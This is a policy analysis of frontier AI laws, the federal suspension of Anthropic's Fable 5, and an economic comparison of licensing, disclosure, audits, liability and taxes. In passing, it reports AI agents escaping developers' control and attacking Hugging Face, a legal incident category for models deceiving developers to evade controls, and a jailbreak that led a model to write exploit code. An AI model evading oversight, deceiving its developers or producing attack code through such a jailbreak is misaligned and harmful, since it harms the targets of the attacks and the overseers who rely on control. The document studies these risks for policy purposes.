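The objections about size and use are compatible, since a bill can cover too few models and require too much of those it covers. But the objection about size cannot have been decisive. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and focuses even more on the largest developers, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The difference was that SB 53 required less of them. Several of the largest developers had fought SB 1047 fiercely,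 according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and they had much less to lose from SB 53.

Newsom's demand for evidence was also hard to satisfy, because he did not say what finding would justify a stricter law. A usable standard would name that finding in advance. For example, the state might require audits once a controlled trial showed that a model doubled a novice's chance of completing the steps needed to make a dangerous virus.

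### How much evidence a law needs

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom, when he announced the veto, said he would work with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other researchers to analyze frontier models and their risks. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the resulting analysis as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which adopts the principle "trust but verify". It advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools. It also recommends publishing safety information, reporting incidents, and using thresholds that officials can adjust as the technology changes.

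Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's main authors, and colleagues had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that researchers did not understand AI risks well enough, and that policy should increase disclosure by developers and improve the monitoring of models in use. They also wanted policymakers to work out in advance which measures should follow if particular capabilities or harms appeared; Newsom's message had no such plan.

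Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that requiring a high bar of evidence for regulation leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Developers also control much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies asked for more research to delay regulation. In their view, the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

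Both groups therefore support laws that produce evidence. They differ mainly over how much evidence a government should require before it goes beyond them. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 on this "evidence dilemma," in which early measures may prove useless but waiting may leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly jump.

The California report also uses the tobacco comparison to argue for making companies reveal their internal research. The comparison is limited because tobacco companies concealed knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody has shown that an AI developer is hiding proof of a comparable harm. But it still shows why legislators who postpone a strict law should not rely on companies to volunteer the evidence.

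### SB 53 as a source of evidence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Those with over $500 million in revenue are "large" and have further duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part in them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

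Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

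Such information could help to justify a stricter law, or to show that one isn't needed. Suppose compulsory audits would cost $50 million a year and prevent half of all accidents of a type that costs $200 million each. The audits would save an average of $100 million for each accident that would otherwise happen, so they would pay for themselves if there would otherwise be more than one accident every two years. Legislators could estimate the accident rate from several years of reports, but would have to guess it without a reporting duty.

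Whether the reports reveal the rate depends on what developers have to report. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm: someone gains access to a model's weights and this causes death or injury, a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury, or a catastrophic risk materializes. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. CalMatters describes the bar for reporting as high but leaves out this fourth kind.

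The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the fourth category, and whether it did is debatable. An earlier version of the bill defined some incidents more broadly, but legislators narrowed several categories to events that caused harm to meet opponents' objections. This excluded many of the near misses that would be most useful for estimating a rare danger.

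A duty that begins when a company "discovers" an incident also gives the company no reason to look for one. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that the law does not define the word. OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI had missed the attack, but a duty to monitor its agents might have.

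Like Federal Trade Commission action against broken promises, the duty to follow a published framework gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. The state could counter this by setting minimum requirements for what a framework contains, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their approach without specifying what it must achieve.

### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

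The main differences between the four laws are in their timing, deadlines and fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties begin** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

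New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul's office also announced a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The version Bores defended before Hochul signed the act would have barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final law omits that ban and is closer to a disclosure requirement.

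Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of each large developer. The law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires auditors to have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the developer must publish a redacted report, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A few provisions, including a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, begin in 2027, but the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the audits and most other duties as starting in 2028.

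TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. This objection is fair when auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate, but less so when they check whether a developer ran the tests listed in its own framework. Developers also still hire their own auditors, which was the underlying cause of the false reports in Gujarat.

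The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

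The European fines are also much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the amount of California's fine, about every 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. California's fine could deter such a company only if the state proved many violations, or if the publicity hurt it more than the fine.

But the Act may not apply to the most dangerous stage of development. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that it generally doesn't cover internal research models or pre-market tests. The July attack came from experimental models during testing. California can at least impose a small fine on a developer that fails to send the state its summaries of internal risks.

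### Have the laws changed what developers do?

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common. The legislature itself found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them reported enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before anyone introduced SB 53, so the existence of those documents in 2026 is no evidence that the law worked. Evidence of new conduct would have to look more like this:

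| Duty under SB 53 | Leading developers' practice before 2026 | Sign of new conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a framework** | Most already did | A company without one publishes it, or vague promises become specific |
| **Publish risk assessments with each model** | Common, but uneven | Companies report tests they used to leave out |
| **Follow the framework** | A voluntary promise | A company delays a release to comply |
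| **Send the state summaries of internal risks** | No legal duty | A summary leads the company to strengthen its safeguards |
| **Report critical incidents** | Voluntary disclosure | Officials learn of incidents that the company would have kept private |

The clearest documented response is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for the California and EU laws. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those laws. Most of the new framework describes existing procedures. For instance, it lets OpenAI report details of the required assessments in its system cards, as SB 53 permits.

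Some of the framework does seem to be new. It adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, to the risks that OpenAI assesses. The EU code requires this and the Preparedness Framework does not track it, so the EU rules are the likely reason for the addition. But the change is modest, because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, has set no risk levels for manipulation and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

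The new framework also has no version of the Preparedness Framework's clause about competitors, so in principle a rival's carelessness would no longer be an excuse, as should be the case under a binding rule. But OpenAI decides what level of remaining risk is acceptable and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold. It can also amend the framework if it publishes its reasons. Because OpenAI has named the new document as its SB 53 framework, breaking a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework may not count as failing to follow its SB 53 framework.

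Incident reports might be better evidence, but the public cannot see them because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will not produce its first anonymised summary before January 2027. The office's official reporting system was not ready when the law took effect, so companies had to report incidents using the contact details on its website. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

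The main court case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. With two named defendants and 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000, though a court might count violations quite differently. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

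During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of these episodes, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it still supports Casper and colleagues' point about who controls the evidence.

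The lawsuit might also produce evidence about competition. The state alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This has not been proven, and even if true, it would not show that rivals caused the haste. But if the case reaches discovery, internal messages could show whether managers kept testing in a flawed environment because of a rival's schedule, because of cost, or because they had misjudged the danger.

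### From incidents to stricter rules

The attacks have already changed California's plans. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry cannot "grade its own homework". Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some he had vetoed in 2024.

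The recommendations followed on 18 November. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. California would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told the state senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and use.

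New evidence has led to proposals for stricter rules, as supporters of disclosure hoped, but SB 53 contributed little to this. The public learned of the July attack from the companies involved, and the Attorney General needed subpoenas to find out more. The proposals mainly show what a disclosure law should have covered from the start.

### How to estimate a law's effect

A researcher could compare developers above and below a legal threshold, before and after the law takes effect. SB 53's revenue threshold offers the closest comparison. A developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but need not publish a framework or risk assessments. Both groups face similar technical problems, so the difference between their changes would estimate the effect of the additional duties:

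effect = (large after − large before) − (small after − small before)

Suppose outside evaluators had at least two weeks to examine 40% of large developers' new models in 2024 and 60% in 2027, while the figure for small developers rose from 20% to 30%. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. Evaluator access is a better outcome to measure than whether a company published a framework, because SB 53 does not require access, whereas publication would show only that companies had complied with the law.

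The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, so the researcher should check that they moved in parallel for several years beforehand. The EU's lower threshold allows another comparison. Models trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> calculations are subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules but not to California's SB 53, while larger models are subject to both. A change that appeared only in the larger models would suggest that SB 53 caused it.

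There are serious obstacles to such a study:

- **Few companies:** only a handful of developers are above the thresholds. One company's change of management could look like an effect of the law, and those just below a threshold may be too few to form a comparison group.
- **Early compliance:** companies could see the law coming. If a developer raised its score on some measure of care from 50 to 60 in 2025 to prepare, and then to 65 in 2026, a study that used 2025 as its baseline would credit the law with 5 points instead of 15.
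- **Overlapping promises:** the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the White House accord covered many of the same companies within about two and a half years. The July attack would also have made developers more careful without any law.
- **Spillovers:** small developers may copy the large ones or prepare to cross the threshold. Their improvement would then make the law look less effective than it was.

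Incident reports would be an especially misleading measure of success because they can increase while the danger falls. A developer's agents might escape its control 100 times in one year, and the developer might notice and report 20 of those escapes. If better monitoring the next year reduced escapes to 80 and caught half of them, the developer would report 40. To avoid this mistake, the state could stage a known number of harmless test escapes and record how many the developer detects.

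With so few companies, the most promising study design compares practices within each company. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not a chatbot's bad medical advice. If a developer gave outside evaluators more time to study catastrophic risks but no more time to study medical errors, competition in general could not easily explain the difference, because the company faced the same rivals in both areas. The July attack could explain it, because it drew attention to catastrophic risks in particular. To separate the law's effect from the attack's, a researcher would need to check when the change began and ask for internal records of release decisions. A memo showing that the company postponed a launch because its framework required another test would be more convincing than a small change in an average.

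Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so the state could ask developers to allow the same measurements in 2027 and have a baseline before the first audit. This would avoid repeating California's omission, but the other obstacles would remain.

### Conflicting rules and smaller companies

Industry groups argue that these laws are costly and vague. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "untethered to measurable standards" and said it risked stifling development without making models much safer, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. Companies also object to following different rules in every state. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 but would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. In December 2025 President Trump signed an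 executive order to discourage state regulation of AI.

The differences so far mostly create extra work rather than conflicts. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. A conflict would arise if one state required what another banned, such as publishing a detail that the second state made confidential. SB 53 reduces duplication by letting the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and it overrides new local rules on the same subject. Audits could become a real burden if several states required separate ones with different methods, but states could prevent that by accepting one another's auditors.

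Lekas's complaint about vague standards is stronger, though it is as much an argument for clearer duties as for no duties. SB 53 became vaguer partly because legislators removed requirements that the industry had opposed, including independent audits starting in 2030.

The thresholds largely address the objection about small companies. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for a hospital will not normally come near 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has only $50 million in revenue must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a few facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It does not need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. The revenue threshold also weakens the argument that large developers could use these laws to keep out newcomers. Smaller businesses may still bear some costs, because large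 developers can pass on new requirements through their contracts.

Bores also doubts that such laws drive companies away. New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017 and on other businesses that hold residents' data in 2019, and Wall Street firms did not leave. This is some evidence against an exodus of AI developers, but banks have many other reasons to be in New York. Moving its headquarters would not help an AI developer much if the laws covered any company that offered its models in the state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so few developers could afford to stop selling in all three.

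Exempting small companies leaves the gap that Newsom identified in 2024, which the legislature acknowledged in SB 53. More efficient training could widen the gap by letting small developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department can only advise, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the legislature will have to pass another law to cover it.

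## Government control over model releases, compared with disclosure, audits and liability

California, New York and Illinois let developers release models without asking permission. In June 2026 the federal government began deciding who could use some new models, without a new law from Congress.

### The interventions of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developers shared it with other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise a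 mandatory licence.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls (the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners), sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

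In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

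The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the opposing account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

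The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked programmers' harmless requests more often. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department's letter recorded that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models too.

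The government asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

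### Stopping a model and judging it

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licence, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. The Center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. A post by the Commerce Secretary, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, also supports it. He said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

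These events show that the US government can remove an American company's model from the market within hours, at least while the model runs on computers the company controls. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) had expected a licensing system to need a dedicated agency, criteria for which models it covers and standards for testing them, all of which would take months or years to set up. The administration blocked a model before finishing any of these.

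It is much harder to say whether officials judged Fable correctly. Anthropic had reason to play down the jailbreak, and the administration had reason to defend its order. Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government ordered the withdrawal of a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and no official has published an assessment that would settle the matter.

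Even if the decision was right, we could infer little from it about the next one. To evaluate a licensing office, we need to know how many dangerous models it misses and how many safe ones it delays, and we cannot estimate either from two cases.

The evidence on whether the government has applied its controls consistently is mixed. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Within two weeks, the government had also restricted GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. However, the defence secretary, whose department was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order against the company. A fair comparison of institutions has to include the possibility of political motives. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example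 of an administration that offers one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The public answers so far are limited.

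| De Mooy's question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| **Which models does the review cover?** | The NSA director decides, using a classified threshold |
| **How long can it last?** | Up to 30 days under the order, but OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month before the limited launch and then waited 12 more days |
| **Who gets early access?** | Roughly 100 organisations by August, with no published criteria |
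| **How can a developer appeal?** | No published procedure |
| **What will the public learn?** | Neither officials nor developers have to publish results or say that a review took place |

The administration finished the framework by the start of August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials claimed that all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure.

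Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A Greek article relaying Politico, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, partly answers the last question. It reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's testing institute until US officials had tested them.

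Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test of hacking ability could help developers train their models to pass it. But De Mooy points out that US officials have long published the thresholds in export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their methods classified. This let companies tell whether a rule applied to them.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein considers it plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses the possibility that export rules are a "strained fit", and Just Security argues that a mandatory licence would need statutory authority. The system may therefore work only while companies prefer cooperating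 to suing, which makes it weak evidence that officials could keep a licensing system going for years.

The framework also leaves large gaps. Its threshold measures only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology. Export controls cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, because the developer has lost control of it (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A check at release also comes too late to prevent an accident during testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

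*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view. It describes the government's benchmark as scaffolding for a workable mandatory system, because any such system needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. That is reasonable, but Congress would have to add the rest of the system, including deadlines, written reasons and appeals. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

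### What each instrument needs to know

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine four proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether compliance is possible, and whether it would reduce the harm each proposal targets at a feasible cost. A rule is technically feasible if engineers agree on a way to do what it requires. For example, a law requiring developers to mark all AI-written text would fail this test if nobody could mark it reliably. A rule is institutionally feasible if some agency has the staff, knowledge and authority to enforce it. They do not consider whether Congress would pass the proposals.

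They find that all four proposals can fail to address the harm they target and can advance one goal at the expense of another. Their main example is the fear that chatbots will help people make biological weapons. They found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as ChatGPT, so restricting chatbots might achieve less than controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials. Models have improved greatly since that comparison, but the right question is still what a model adds to existing tools, which Anthropic and the administration were arguing about in June.

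Liability and taxes are the main alternatives outside their list. Shavell gives four factors for choosing between liability and rules. Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability. For the largest disasters, a company might be unable to pay or might never be sued, and both possibilities favour rules. The fourth factor, running costs, depends on how many models an office has to examine. Courts spend nothing on a model that harms nobody, but reviewing a few dozen frontier models a year need not cost much compared with what developers spend on training them.

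Using both regulation and liability may be better than choosing one. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and companies discount harm they may never have to pay for.

A tax could solve the problem of payment by charging companies in advance for the danger they create. It would work even if an accident later bankrupted the company or victims couldn't prove who caused it. But officials would have to estimate the danger before any harm occurred, whereas a court can measure the damage afterward.

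| | Information it needs | Who holds it | Effect on the incentive to race | How it fails | Cost of correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | Whether a model is safe enough to release | Mostly the developer, until officials test the model | Removes the reward for skipping tests if officials usually notice | Officials miss dangerous models, delay safe ones or favour some companies | Weeks of lost use after a wrong refusal, but no recall after a wrong approval if the weights are public |
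| **Disclosure** | What the developer tested and found | The developer | Small, though rivals may trust each other more | Reports are vague or selective, and nobody checks them | Low, since the developer can publish a correction |
| **Audit** | Whether the developer's tests and records are sound | The developer, then the auditor | Small unless a bad result brings a penalty | Auditors please their clients or disagree about standards | The price and delay of a second audit |
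| **Liability with insurance** | Who caused the harm and how large it was, plus a risk estimate for the insurer | Victims, the developer and insurers each hold part | Lowers the reward for haste by what the company expects to pay | Victims cannot prove the cause, or the damage exceeds the assets and insurance | Years of appeals, though insurers can change premiums at renewal |
| **Tax** | The expected harm from each risky choice | Nobody has it reliably | Lowers the reward for haste by the amount of the tax | Officials set the wrong rate, or tax something easy to measure that has little to do with danger | A new rate or a refund, but no remedy for harm already done |

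Disclosure is the easiest of these instruments to correct, but it does the least to slow a race by itself. Its main value may be in supporting the other instruments, since officials, insurers and courts all need information that developers hold.

### One skipped test under five instruments

Suppose a developer with assets of $40 billion has a new model ready except for a three-month safety test. Releasing without the test would earn it an extra $1.5 billion and give customers an extra $1 billion in benefits. But the untested model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion, and a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs them $500 billion. The test would prevent both. In billions of dollars, the expected harm from skipping it is

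0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.2

Skipping the test therefore costs society a net $2.7 billion ($5.2 billion − $2.5 billion). If no law makes the developer pay, it skips the test anyway and gains $1.5 billion.

If a rival is about to launch, releasing three months earlier also lets the developer take $4.5 billion of profit from that rival, which raises the developer's total gain to $6 billion. Society gains nothing from this transfer, so its net loss is still $2.7 billion.

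**Disclosure.** If the developer has to publish that it skipped the test, some customers may leave. Suppose this costs it $0.5 billion. It still gains $1 billion by skipping the test, or $5.5 billion if the rival is close. Disclosure would remove the smaller gain only if customers cared enough to withdraw a total of $1.5 billion of profit, even though most victims of the catastrophe would be other people.

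**Audits.** Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of finding the skipped test after release, and the developer then pays a fine of $600 million. That is the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The expected fine is $480 million, so the developer still skips the test. With a close rival, the fine would have to exceed $7.5 billion to deter the developer, which is 7,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

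**Liability and insurance.** If victims always win in court, the developer expects to pay 0.02 × 10 = $0.2 billion for the smaller accident. In the catastrophe it can lose only its $40 billion, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 40 = $0.4 billion instead of $5 billion. The total of $0.6 billion is too small to make the developer run the test. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell's later survey of accident law covers.

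Compulsory insurance makes more money available to pay damages. If the law required $100 billion of cover for a catastrophe, with the developer's own assets liable beyond that, skipping the test would cost the developer $1.6 billion in higher premiums and expected losses, which is just enough to make it run the test if no rival is close. This works only if the insurer knows whether the developer ran the test, because otherwise it would charge the same premium either way. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the cost would fall to $0.8 billion and the developer would skip the test. Insurers might also refuse to sell so much cover for a disaster that has never happened.

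Officials could tax the release of an untested model at $5.2 billion, the full expected harm. A developer without a close rival would then run the test. But if officials thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% instead of 1%, they would charge only $1.2 billion, which is too little. A tax on computing power would not affect whether the developer runs the test, because the tested and untested models use the same amount in training.

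When a developer has a close rival, even the correct tax fails, because the developer gains $6 billion and pays only $5.2 billion in tax. Full damages would fail for the same reason, even if the company could afford to pay them. Both make the developer count the harm to outsiders, but only a charge larger than that harm could also cancel the contest effect.

**A licence.** Give the licensing officials the same 80% chance of noticing a skipped test as the auditor, but let them check before release. If they notice, the developer has to run the three-month test after all and loses one further month. Let *d* be the chance that they notice and *g* the value to the developer of each month saved. Its expected gain from skipping the test is

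(1 − *d*) × 3*g* − *d* × *g* = (3 − 4*d*) × *g*

This is negative whenever *d* is above 75%, however large *g* is. The punishment is a delay, and a developer loses more from a delay when being first is worth more.

| | Gain from skipping the test, no close rival | Gain from skipping the test, close rival |
|---|---|---|
| **No law** | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| **Disclosure** | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
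| **Audit with a $600 million fine** | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| **Liability without insurance** | $0.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| **Liability with $100 billion of insurance** | −$0.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| **Tax equal to the expected harm** | −$3.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| **Licence, 80% chance of detection** | −$0.1 billion | −$0.4 billion |

Only the licence makes the developer run the test both with and without a close rival. But if officials noticed 70% of skipped tests instead of 80%, skipping would be profitable in both cases. Nobody outside the government knows what share the federal review would notice, so the events of June do not show whether it is above or below 75%.

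A licence also imposes costs on developers that would have run the test anyway. If every review adds a month, each release loses about $0.8 billion in profits and benefits to customers, even without counting any rival. Since a skipped test costs society $2.7 billion, the licence is worthwhile only if at least 31% of developers would otherwise skip it. If a review takes a week, the figure falls to about 7%. The case for a licence therefore depends on how quickly officials work and how often developers would skip the test without one. Existing evidence on competition does not show how often that would happen.

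Liability does better when the possible damage is limited. If the smaller accident were the only danger, the expected harm would be $0.2 billion and the test would not be worth a three-month delay. A developer that had to pay for accidents would rightly release the model without the test, while a licence that always required it would waste $2.3 billion. It makes sense to rely mainly on the courts for harm that a company can pay for, and to use checks before release for harm that it could never repay.

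The instruments can also work together. A disclosure duty would help victims prove that a developer had skipped a test. An auditor who could hold back a release until the developer had run the test would have the same effect on the developer's choice about whether to run it as a licensing office. The law could limit the auditor to checking whether the developer had completed its tests, which takes less judgement than deciding whether the model is safe.

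### Making society harder to hurt

All five instruments try to change what developers do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that hospitals, banks, power companies and governments can withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whichever model caused it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will largely determine how fast its effects arrive.

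The June order contains measures of this kind. It set up a clearinghouse where government and industry look for software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, many models could find the flaws described in the Amazon report. Repairing those flaws would protect against attackers using any of these models, whereas withdrawing Fable removed only one.

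Resilience also reduces harm from models whose developers US law cannot reach. If better defences halved the damage from both accidents in the example, the expected harm from the untested model would fall from $5.2 billion to $2.6 billion, and the expected harm from an equally dangerous foreign model would fall by the same amount. A US licence would not reduce the harm from a foreign model that was available only abroad, where attackers could still use it against American targets.

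But the developer still gains $1.5 billion by skipping the test, or $6 billion with a close rival, so its incentive has not changed. The public and the potential victims pay for the defences. Resilience therefore reduces the damage from the hazard externality without making developers take that damage into account, and it does not change the contest effect.

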